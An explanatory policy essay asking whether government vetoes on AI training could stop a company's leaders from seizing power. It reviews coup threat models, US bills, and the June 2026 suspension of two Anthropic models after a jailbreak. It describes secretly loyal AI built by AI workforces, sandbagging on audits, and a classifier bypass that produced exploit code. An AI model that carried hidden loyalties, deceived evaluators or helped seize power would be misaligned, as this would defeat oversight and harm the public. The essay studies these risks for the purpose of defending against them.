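# Can a Government Veto on AI Training Stop a Company from Seizing Power?

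## What a training veto is and what it would have to prevent

A training veto is a legal rule that forbids a company to start or continue a large AI training run without approval from the host government, meaning the national government of the country where the company's computers are located. Researchers and campaigners have proposed such rules since at least 2023, mostly to prevent accidents with very capable models or their misuse by criminals and hostile states. Some writers on AI also fear that a company, or the few people who lead it, could use its models to take control of a state or society by unlawful or unaccountable means. Such a corporate power grab is a different problem from an unsafe model, and a rule that addresses one may do little about the other.

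### What a training run produces

Training is the long computation that sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The file that holds them is called the model's weights, and anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model. Inference is running a trained model to get work out of it. Post-training is further training after the main run, usually smaller, that adds skills or changes behaviour, such as teaching a model to refuse certain requests. Internal deployment is a company's use of a model for its own work, whether or not it releases the model to anyone else.

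Laws measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it performs. A compute threshold is the number of FLOP above which a rule applies. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-2 took about 2 × 10^21 FLOP and GPT-4 about 2 × 10^25. He describes 10^26 as the emerging line for extra scrutiny. Regulators would rather regulate dangerous abilities directly, he explains, but people often discover what a system can do only after a company has trained or even released it, and by then someone may have stolen the weights. A company does know roughly how large a run will be before it starts. FLOP is still a crude proxy for dangerous abilities, and LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using a threshold only as a filter that triggers a closer look, with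 some way to update the number.

### Where training licences come from

An early version of the idea appears in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), whose twenty-four authors came from universities, think tanks and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Their main example was the licence to sell a drug. A developer would similarly need permission to release a powerful model widely. They then argued that a licence to release might come too late, and that a licence to develop could be "a useful complement". Thieves can take a model before its release, and companies test and use models internally well before the public sees them. Companies may never release some models, and use them instead to produce inventions to sell. The precedents they gave for approval at the development stage were experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate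 in the United States before anyone may fly them, and dangerous pathogens, whose holders must register with the government and submit to inspection. They thought licences were justified only for the riskiest activities, where other regulation looked inadequate.

Belfield proposed a sequence in which companies would first notify the government of a planned frontier run, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually need pre-approval, much as some biological experiments and rocket launches do now. Auditors would receive usage reports from the largest data centres. One method he cites is to send cryptographic challenges to random chips, since a chip that fails to answer in time may be in use for an undeclared run. Governments would halt runs that broke the rules, and could make access to large numbers of advanced chips conditional on compliance.

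The campaign group ControlAI proposes three licences in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. A company would need a training licence for any model above 10^25 FLOP, a data centre would need a compute licence if it can perform more than 10^17 FLOP per second, and a developer who builds on a licensed model would need an application licence. A data centre running at 10^17 FLOP per second would take 10^8 seconds, a little over three years, to complete a 10^25 FLOP training run, so a data centre that could do it in a few months would be far above the compute limit. ControlAI would also ban certain abilities, including the ability to improve other AI systems, even in models below the thresholds. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes a worldwide "Compute Pause Button" that would cut off the chips needed for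 dangerous runs.

These authors were mainly worried about dangers other than the company itself. Anderljung and colleagues wrote of severe risks "via misuse or accident", Belfield wanted no "unsafe, insecure or secret" runs, and ControlAI's stated concern is human extinction. Belfield comes close to asking who should hold such power when he argues that a joint public-private project among allies could be more legitimate than one run by large technology companies, but he proposes a different owner rather than a stricter permit.

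An application of the kind Belfield describes would contain evidence of the model's expected capabilities and risks, details of information security, and plans for testing. A chief executive who intended to seize power with the finished model could supply all of this truthfully. The model might be safe in the sense that it did what its owner wanted. The security conditions could even help the chief executive, since measures that protect the weights from theft also reduce the number of people who can use them.

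### How a company's leaders could use AI to take power

In April 2025 the research institute Forethought published *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar. It starts from the observation that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, and that these people sometimes refuse. A would-be ruler might no longer need their cooperation if AI systems surpassed the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar thought such systems were well beyond the AI of the time. They name three risk factors.

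Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could help a small group seize power. The first is singular loyalty, where an institution replaces its staff with AI systems that obey only its leader. The second is secret loyalty, where somebody trains a system to serve one person's interests while it appears to serve its users and passes its tests. The third is exclusive access, where a handful of people control capabilities that nobody else can match. To show the possible scale, they assume that the largest AI company could have about 10^23 FLOP per second of computing capacity by 2030. Estimates of the human brain's computation range from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second, so if AI matched the brain's efficiency, the company could run between a million and ten billion copies of a human-level worker, using its computing capacity for inference rather than training.

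A head of state is best placed to exploit singular loyalty in an army, because the army already answers to him. A company's leaders command no army, but they could replace their own researchers with obedient AI systems, which would remove the employees most likely to notice anything wrong. In the scenario that Davidson and colleagues treat as most serious for companies, the chief executive then orders this AI workforce to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. That generation designs its successors with the same hidden loyalty, and one of them is eventually used in military systems. Exclusive access to advanced AI is even easier for a company's leaders to obtain. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview, Davidson told Filan that AI companies have it by default, whereas a government would have to intervene heavily in development to get it. With exclusive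 access, leaders could look for ways to hack military AI, plan an unusually skillful political campaign, or secretly develop and build autonomous weapons. Secretly building weapons is the only military route in Davidson and colleagues' report that does not require the army to have adopted AI first.

The force required may be modest. Davidson relies on the political scientist Naunihal Singh, whose book *Seizing Power* explains military coups as contests over expectations, in which soldiers want to be on the winning side, so a small faction can prevail by convincing the rest that it has already won. Davidson thinks controlling perhaps 10% of military AI systems would be enough if the other 90% were designed to do nothing in a constitutional crisis.

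Davidson acknowledges serious obstacles. In April 2025 he and his co-authors judged that it would be very difficult to plant a hidden loyalty in a prominent model without anyone noticing, because the training takes a lot of technical work. A company would also have to worry that, years later, a new testing method might expose the loyalty in a stored copy of the weights, or that someone would find the training records. Armies use hundreds of specialised systems, and contractors review the designs, so a loyalty in a general-purpose model may never reach the weapons. Filan adds that a leader who can train an AI to hide its aims should fear that it is hiding some from him too. Davidson partly agrees, saying that a plotter would need to push his systems into the military faster than he otherwise would, and that fear of misaligned AI might restrain him. He puts the probability of an AI-enabled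 coup in the United States at roughly 10%, a number he calls "very made up" and that covers coups by presidents as well as companies.

A company attempts a power grab, in this sense, when it uses unlawful or hidden means to put itself beyond correction by courts and legislatures. Commercial success is different, because a company may become immensely rich, dominate its market and lobby hard for laws that suit it while courts can still rule against it and a legislature can still tax it, regulate it or break it up. The boundary is clear at the extremes but not in between. Davidson and colleagues observe that some conduct useful for a coup differs only in degree from legal activity such as lobbying, and that planting a secret loyalty may not be illegal. They also expect the most likely offender to seek moderate amounts of power at first. So a company that will attempt a grab in three years may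 look no different, when it applies for a training permit, from one that never will, and its leaders may not yet know that they will attempt one.

*AI-Enabled Coups* recommends three groups of remedies. The first is rules for the legitimate use of AI, written into laws, contracts and the specifications to which companies train their models. Under these rules, AI systems should follow the law and refuse to help plant hidden loyalties, governments should buy military AI from several suppliers, and no private company should develop weapons with AI without government oversight. The second group is technical measures to enforce the rules: guardrails that hold up under attack, audits for hidden objectives, security against senior executives as well as outsiders, and trial attacks to test these protections. The third group would give more people power over AI through disclosure of what models can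 do and how companies use their computing capacity, protection for whistleblowers, stronger boards, wider access to advanced capabilities, and safeguards against a coup in any centralised national project.

The training veto is one line in this long list, in the passage on sharing out decisions, where the authors suggest that regulation might require companies to "seek approval prior to certain dangerous AI developments or deployments". They are more hopeful about contracts between governments and AI companies, which they think are easier to arrange. But a veto has an advantage over most of the other items, because a chief executive cannot abolish an agency's power to refuse by himself, the way he can dismiss a security team or rewrite an internal policy.

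### Five conditions

For a training veto to stop a corporate power grab, all of the following have to be true.

1. The grab requires a new training run, and the rule covers that run.
2. The host government knows about the run.
3. The run is within the government's legal and physical reach.
4. The government can judge what the run is for and what it will produce.
5. The government refuses, and can enforce the refusal.

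The first condition is easy to overlook. Once a company has a sufficiently capable model, it can exploit exclusive access by running the model without further training, and it could instil a hidden loyalty through post-training. Davidson and colleagues note that technical staff routinely adjust models during research and that any such adjustment could produce a model that breaks its original rules. ControlAI's application licence is meant to catch changes to approved models, but it grants automatic approval to changes that bring no significant gain in capability, and a model's loyalty can be changed without such a gain.

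To meet the conditions of knowledge and reach, the state must be able to find a run and act against the people and machines involved. The *Frontier AI Regulation Blueprint*, from the Cambridge research programme AI:FAR, lists the capacity to detect, investigate and prosecute unlicensed runs as a requirement for a licensing system, and marks it "Not Started". Judgement is difficult because an agency that decides before training has no model to examine. Even if it can halt a run in progress or inspect earlier models, it may be testing with weaker AI than the company has, and Davidson and colleagues warn that a secretly loyal model could underperform on purpose. The last condition, refusal, is partly political. Anderljung and colleagues feared that an agency short of expertise would come to depend on the industry it regulates, and the discretion to refuse would also let a government use permits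 against companies it dislikes.

Suppose, for illustration only, that each of the five conditions has an independent 80% chance of holding. The chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If each has a 90% chance, that rises to about 59%. For the veto to work nine times out of ten, each condition would have to hold about 98% of the time.

The conditions a veto depends on are not independent. If each holds 80% of the time, the chance that all of them hold together could be anywhere from zero to 80%, depending on how the failures overlap. It is 80% if they all fail together, so that everything works in four cases out of five and nothing works in the fifth. A large technical lead could produce this pattern, because a company far ahead of its rivals may already own a model good enough for seizing power, and it also has money for lobbying, sites abroad, and better AI than the auditors. An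 80% success rate would then overstate the protection, because the veto would fail in the cases where the company is most able to seize power.

At the lower end, the failures never coincide, and every case has exactly one gap. Deliberate evasion pushes the result toward this end. A strict and competent agency at home makes it more attractive to train abroad or make do with an existing model. Someone who means to evade the rule needs only one of the five conditions to fail and can choose which, so multiplying the five averages probably overstates the veto's chance of working when a leader has planned the power grab in advance.

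Not every leader will have done so. Davidson and colleagues think that many people who might seize power are opportunists who would act only if they had an easy chance, and that modest obstacles could prevent most attempts even if a determined person could get round them. A refused or delayed permit is one such obstacle, and so is the difficulty of hiding a run, which may mean using fewer chips, moving the work or splitting it into pieces.

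How much a delay helps depends on the speed of progress. Davidson, cited in the same paper, estimates a 40% chance that, in the four months after AI research becomes fully automatic, better software alone would bring as much progress as three years at the recent pace. If so, holding the leading company back for four months could let its rivals catch up and end its exclusive access. But if rivals wait for permits while the leader trains without one, the veto would increase the leader's advantage. An article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, warns that overbroad licensing rules could lock in the dominance of a few powerful companies. Having fewer leading companies makes exclusive access more likely.

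Criminal law adds a further deterrent. The regulator ControlAI proposes could revoke licences, delete a company's AI systems and pursue offenders criminally. Under a licensing law, an engineer or data centre operator who learns of a secret training run has evidence of an offence, rather than of an unusual business decision, and so has a personal reason to refuse to take part or to report it. This protection weakens as companies hand research over to AI systems, because fewer people could testify. Davidson and colleagues therefore propose that separate human teams keep control of the different stages of development even after a company could automate them all.

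## The training permit in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act contains a version of the training veto. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced it on 3 September 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that the full text was not yet out. The sponsors introduced the bill on 23 September (H.R. 10538 in the House). It would permanently ban superintelligence (roughly, AI that outperforms people at most mental work), pause the development of other advanced AI, and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence.

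Earlier advocates of training licences worried mostly about accidents, thieves and hostile states. Sanders and Casar share those concerns but also name the companies' leaders as part of the problem. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* quotes the senator saying that humanity's future cannot be left to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs". At the bill's introduction, Casar warned of superintelligence "wielded by the wrong humans or by rogue AI".

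### A pause, then a charter

Accounts of the bill differ on whether it contains a permit. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, describes a pause that lasts until a new regulator has "clear rules and model review processes". *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison*, an article in the Pakistani newspaper The News International, describes a permitting process in which the department licenses AI companies and authorises advanced development, but it cites no source for the bill's terms.

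The two descriptions cover successive stages. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, which links to the bill text and its official section-by-section summary, reports that the pause would start at once and cover systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. The pause would end once the department had hired all its staff and written clear rules. From then on, companies could develop or sell advanced AI only if the department had granted them a charter. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the department's rules would have to require companies to submit plans before development and obtain final approval before public deployment.

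The bill clearly requires permission for the company and for the release. For a single training run, the company would submit a plan, but it is less clear whether the department must approve that plan before training starts. The word "final" suggests some earlier approval, as does The News International's account, but the Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), mentions approval only before deployment. Much would depend on rules the department has yet to write.

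To stop one training run, an agency that can only grant or withhold a charter would have to threaten the company's whole business, including the parts that hospitals, banks and government offices use every day. An agency that rules on each run is more likely to refuse one because it can do so without disrupting the rest of the business.

A charter, though, has the advantage of directing attention to the company rather than the model. US bank regulators look at a new bank's organisers and proposed directors before they let it open. A department worried about corporate power grabs could similarly refuse a charter to any company in which one person can order changes to a model without anyone else finding out. The sponsors' summaries contain no such test, and the abilities the sponsors want the department to look for are all abilities of the AI system.

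The pause is in some ways stronger than the permit that follows it. An agency deciding whether to permit a run has to judge what the run is for, which is the condition an applicant can most easily get around by lying. During the pause, every run above the threshold is illegal, so no one has to judge its purpose. If no company yet had a model good enough for seizing power, the pause would be about as effective as a training veto can be. But if one company already had such a model, the pause could help it. Running a finished model is not development in the ordinary sense, so that company could keep using its model while its American rivals waited.

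How long companies waited would depend on the president, who nominates cabinet secretaries, and the Senate, which confirms them. A president who disliked the law would do better to staff the department quickly with people who would write weak rules, because leaving it understaffed would prolong a pause he opposed.

### Where the line falls

The threshold of 10^25 operations is low by current standards. Belfield estimates that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took twice that. The other Senate bill with a compute threshold, S. 2938 by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, sets it at 10^26, according to Congress Docket, a site that tracks legislation. A model trained with as much compute as GPT-4 would fall under the Sanders–Casar pause but not the Hawley–Blumenthal bill.

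Any fixed compute threshold will go out of date. Davidson and his co-authors assume a company with 10^23 FLOP per second in 2030. If that company could use all of it at full speed on one job, it would reach 10^25 FLOP in 100 seconds and 10^26 in about 17 minutes. A threshold set in 2026 would then require a government decision on routine experiments, and the agency would either be overwhelmed by applications or approve them without reading them.

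The News International reports that the bill would let the secretary of the new department alone set and update a "rolling threshold". S. 2938 also allows a new definition, but the energy secretary would have to propose it by rule and Congress would have to approve it. A secretary acting alone could keep up with the technology and lower the threshold within weeks after a surprise, but a company that wanted to escape review would need to persuade only one official to raise it. Requiring a vote in Congress makes a quiet exemption much harder, but it also slows every useful correction. If the main worry is a company with influence over the executive branch, a sensible compromise, which neither bill adopts on these accounts, would let the secretary lower the threshold alone and require Congress to approve any increase.

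### A ban on systems that could overthrow the government

The bill's definition of superintelligence has two parts, and the sponsors changed their wording of both between the announcement and the introduction. In the September 3 summary, a system qualified if it could match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it to do so. It also qualified if it could plan and bring about humanity's loss of power, for example by "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". The September 23 release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes an AI that exceeds humans "across most domains", or that could destroy or disempower humanity, "including by overthrowing the federal government". This version leaves out systems that only match humans and systems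 that someone could easily modify to qualify, and it drops the word "undermining".

The first part needed narrowing because the earlier wording, read literally, might have banned models already on sale, many of which match an ordinary adult at writing, translation, arithmetic and programming. But "most domains" is still vague. Somebody has to decide which domains count and whether to compare the model with an average adult or a leading expert, and two honest people could easily reach opposite answers about the same model. Now that the phrase about easy modification is gone, a company could also train a model that falls just short of the definition and make up the difference with post-training.

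Only the part of the definition about overthrowing the government addresses a power grab, and it does so awkwardly. Planning a coup takes only text, and existing models could presumably write a bad plan. Carrying one out depends on what the system can access. The same model might be harmless on an isolated test computer and very dangerous if it controlled a tenth of an army's autonomous weapons, the share Davidson thinks could be enough for a coup. An official who reviews a training plan in advance doesn't know what the model will be able to do or what anyone will later connect it to.

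It is also unclear whether a system must be able to overthrow the government by itself to count as superintelligent, or only to help someone do it. In the scenarios that Davidson et al. describe, AI helps a person take power, and that person supplies the money, access and orders. If the system must be able to act alone, a very capable assistant that helps a chief executive take power is legal. If helping is enough, the ban might cover good hacking tools and perhaps an excellent AI campaign strategist, which nobody seems to intend. A defendant could also argue that a coup doesn't disempower humanity, as the statute requires, because a country ruled by one man is still ruled by a human being. A court might well reject this argument, since the sponsors listed the overthrow of the government as an example, but the statute's phrase describes a rebellion by machines better than a coup by their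 owner.

A less prominent provision may do more than the permit to stop a company from seizing power. Roll Call reports that the bill bans AI systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify their own functions. Casar said the bill would also immediately halt the capacity "for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". These abilities match the routes to power in Davidson's work quite closely, since a secret loyalty requires deception, an obedient AI workforce must be able to develop new models, and a leader who secretly arms himself needs help designing weapons.

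The bill may not prohibit all these abilities. Stan describes a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign for the department to watch for, which is much weaker than a ban. A ban on the capacity to deceive cannot be taken literally, because any model that can write a convincing villain in a novel can write a lie. The department would have to interpret the phrase as a tendency it can measure, and a company would have every reason to dispute the measurement.

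The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as "subverting shutdown commands or conducting unauthorized cyberattacks". This is sensible protection against a model that escapes control, but it does very little to stop a chief executive who plans to seize power, because he would want a system that obeys shutdown commands and attacks only when authorised. The sponsors' summaries leave open the important question of who could authorise an attack.

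### Penalties for the company and its staff

Sanders and Casar propose dissolving companies that violate the bans, which they call a corporate death penalty, and imprisoning individuals for up to 20 years. They compare the prison term with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The penalties also apply to attempts to get round the bans. The News International also reports that individual employees would be barred from the industry for ten years.

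For someone planning to seize the state, the bill's prison term adds little to existing law, because seditious conspiracy, an agreement to overthrow the US government by force, already carries up to 20 years. But a prosecutor has to prove that agreement. Under the bill, proving the unlawful training would be enough, perhaps years before anyone had planned a coup. Any licensing law gives engineers a reason to refuse to work on a hidden training run, and the bill's ten-year exclusion would strengthen that reason.

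Dissolution is harder to use because the company's model weights would pass to someone else along with its other property. The sponsors provide for supervised destruction of superintelligence, but their summaries don't specify what would happen to a dissolved company's other advanced models. A buyer might end up with the same exclusive access that made the first owner dangerous.

### Training, release and internal use

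The government can stop the company from training a model, releasing it to others, or using it internally. These powers have quite different effects on a power grab.

If the government blocks only release, the company keeps the weights and can run the model on its own computers as much as it likes, while the public, rival companies and possibly most of the government go without it. The government would then be enforcing the company's exclusive access. The company would lose sales, which matters if it needs the money to keep going, and a review before release would show officials what the model can do. Release review also helps somewhat against a secret loyalty, because a hidden loyalty has to spread into other institutions before it gives anyone control of them. It helps least against a leader who wants to keep the model to himself.

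S. 2938 regulates the release of AI systems, and only mildly. Under the text on Congress.wiki, nobody may deploy an advanced system "for use in interstate or foreign commerce" without complying with the bill's duties, which include giving the government detailed information about the system's training and architecture. The Department of Energy would set up an evaluation programme within 90 days of enactment. A company that complied could apparently release its model even if the test results were alarming, because the ban depends on cooperation rather than on the results. The minimum fine is $1 million a day, or $365 million a year. Sanders and Casar say that AI companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars, so a company about to gain a decisive lead might simply pay the fine, unless the courts set it far above the minimum.

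Unlike the Sanders–Casar summaries, S. 2938 includes a "significant erosion of civil liberties or markets" in its definition of an "adverse AI incident", alongside loss of control and threats to critical infrastructure, according to Congress Docket's summary. A model used to monopolise an industry or suppress opponents could therefore fall under this definition even if it worked exactly as its owner wished.

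In June 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, issued a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, the draft is nearly 270 pages long and would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, a permanent legal basis and $100 million a year for three years. The centre would write voluntary standards and evaluate AI systems, and large frontier developers would have to report critical safety incidents. The section-by-section summary from Trahan's office lists "independent verification organization" among the defined terms, which suggests a role for outside auditors. Neither description mentions a power to refuse a training run.

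The draft would also stop states from regulating the development of frontier models. States could still pass general laws that happen to affect AI, and could regulate models after deployment. If "deployment" means release, states could not apply AI rules to a model that a company trains and keeps for itself, and the federal government could not veto it either. Of the four arrangements, this is the worst for preventing a company from seizing power. The draft is meant to solve a different problem, which Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and co-sponsor, described as "a patchwork of fifty different state laws".

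Anthropic's own draft, published in October 2026 after the suspension of two of its models in June, does cover development and internal use. But the Commerce Department would be the only agency that could suspend either one, and it would have to go through a judge. Requiring a judge protects companies whose politics the president dislikes, and a president who could shut down any AI company at will would himself be a danger. But while a company without a permit must wait for an answer, a company facing suspension could carry on until the government had gathered enough evidence to convince a court, and most of that evidence would be on the company's own servers.

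| Proposal | What the government could block | Who decides, and on what finding | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar bill | Training, through the pause and then the charter; release, through final approval; internal use only where a ban on the system itself applies | The new department, under rules it has yet to write | The pause starts at once; no deadline for approvals in the sponsors' summaries |
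| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (S. 2938) | Release only | The Energy Department runs the evaluations; the ban applies if the developer fails to cooperate | Programme within 90 days of enactment |
| Trahan–Obernolte draft | Nothing before release | Nobody; the Commerce centre evaluates and issues voluntary standards | Not applicable |
| Anthropic's draft | Training and internal use, by suspension | The Commerce Department, through a judge | As fast as a court will act |

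State laws already in force rely on disclosure and audits, and none makes a company wait for approval before it trains a model. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, makes the largest developers publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. It also requires them to send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. This requirement is unusual and valuable because it covers models that outsiders never see. But the act gives state officials no power to stop a company from using a model, even if a summary alarms them.

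Sharing AI models with the federal government before public release is voluntary. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* notes that President Trump signed an executive order in June creating a process for developers to do so. A company planning to seize power could decline to take part, or could share its commercial models and withhold the one it planned to use to seize power.

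### The argument over permits

Supporters of the Sanders–Casar bill mainly cite the companies' own promises, which the bill would make mandatory. The sponsors point out that Meta said it would "stop development" of models it could not operate safely, that OpenAI said it would "halt further development" of such models, and that Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. Casar told reporters that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry". Some employees of AI companies also endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Scholz, who spoke for himself, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path.

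These endorsements matter for the veto because people inside the companies would be the first to know of an illegal run, and the bill would work much better if a fair number of them thought it legitimate.

Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake" in a statement from ITIF (2026). He pointed to medical breakthroughs, scientific research, productivity and lower costs for families. Casar replies that the bill would not pause all AI, and he too expects medical breakthroughs from the systems it leaves alone. They disagree about how much of the benefit depends on models trained with more than 10^25 operations. If most of it does, a long pause would deprive patients and workers who have no part in anyone's plan to seize power.

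Others accept the danger but doubt that the bill is the right response. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". He had earlier called for an enforceable and verifiable deal between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. Their objection has some force when applied to power grabs, because a pause that binds only American companies takes away an American chief executive's lead and may give it to a foreign one. Congress could not imprison that executive or dissolve the foreign company. The bill would direct the government to seek international bans and use export controls, but those depend on other countries and would take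 longer than the pause, which starts on the first day.

None of these bills was law in the weeks after the November 2026 elections. Before them, the Los Angeles Times reported that the Sanders–Casar bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Afterwards, The News International reported that a Democratic majority was coming in and that the bill was gaining momentum. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence to be at the top of the Democratic agenda "on day one". It was still unclear whether moderate Democrats would support the bill.

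The majority alone cannot enact the bill. Bills that have not passed expire when the old Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors would have to introduce theirs again. Trump, who told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", can veto it until his term ends in January 2029, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both chambers. A federal training permit before then would need either his agreement or many Republican votes. Otherwise, companies could train without a permit for at least two more years, subject to whatever other powers the executive branch chose to use against them.

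## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

In June 2026, three months before Sanders and Casar announced their bill, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreigners access to two models the company had released three days earlier. The department needed no new law to do this, and Anthropic switched the models off for everybody. The order is the best available evidence of how fast the US government can act against a leading AI company and how such a company responds, although it came too late to be a training veto because both models were finished and in use.

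### From release to shutdown

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and gave it only to a small group of organisations defending important systems. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, small AI systems that check each conversation and block dangerous requests.

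Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 that week and found a way around its safeguards (a jailbreak). *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic at once. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also raised it on a call with White House officials about another matter, and they sent him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026).

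Accounts of Friday 12 June conflict. An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government phoned at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat, and offered no details. Anthropic kept the models running past the deadline. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives 5:21 p.m. as the time a letter arrived from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

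Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence from his department before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He did not order a shutdown, and Americans could lawfully have kept using both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it could obey immediately only by cutting off everyone. The written order worked in less than five hours, after a phone call setting a deadline had failed that afternoon.

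### The settlement

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. Tom Brown, a co-founder and the company's chief compute officer, later met Lutnick, while the chief executive, Dario Amodei, stayed in the background. People familiar with the talks said this had reduced friction, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

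Lutnick relaxed the order in a second letter on 26 June, allowing Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees and to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. The list covered more than 100 US institutions, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, stayed under the original restriction for another four days, so Anthropic's foreign employees still needed a licence to use it.

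On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement altogether, and Anthropic restored public access the next day. Lutnick's letter listed three commitments by the company, which the law firm Spencer Fane summarised in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026): to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic's own announcement added that it would give government evaluators early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, notify officials of serious jailbreaks, and set aside staff and computing capacity for joint research. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* notes that the exact terms remain undisclosed, and that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restriction if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. He set no criteria for doing so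 and offered no hearing or appeal.

These commitments would help the government learn about new models, but Anthropic promised access before a "broad release", so the promise does not cover a model kept for internal use. The promise to report malicious activity is of little use if the person misusing the model runs the company.

### Did the jailbreak justify the order?

Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. When Anthropic tested other models on the same material, several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could reproduce the exploit code, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist to whom Anthropic showed the Amazon report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions any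 defender would ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic.

A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. According to Herrera and Nolan, officials maintained that the jailbreak unlocked dangerous abilities, but the government has published no tests to support this. Most of the evidence against the officials' claim comes from Anthropic, which had a lot of money at stake, but it named the models it used, and others can repeat the comparison. Anthropic has the better case on the narrow question of what the jailbreak made possible.

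The government may have been worried about more than the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had given officials a list of 111 organisations that would get access to an earlier Mythos model. Officials approved the list, and Anthropic then told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut that company off when the government asked, according to a source close to Anthropic, but the Post reported that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. The settlement is consistent with separate worries about access and the jailbreak. An approved list limited who could use Mythos 5, and Fable 5 returned only after Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases.

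Politics may also have played a part. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge later called the Pentagon's measures "illegal and baseless", according to a WNYC headline. That ruling did not concern the Commerce order, and there is some evidence that Commerce was not simply punishing a disliked company. Within two weeks, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners at the administration's request, and an official told Axios that no other company's model had yet reached the level of Mythos. Still, if the order was partly retaliation, the government used its power against a company for refusing to supply tools that a head of state planning a coup would want.

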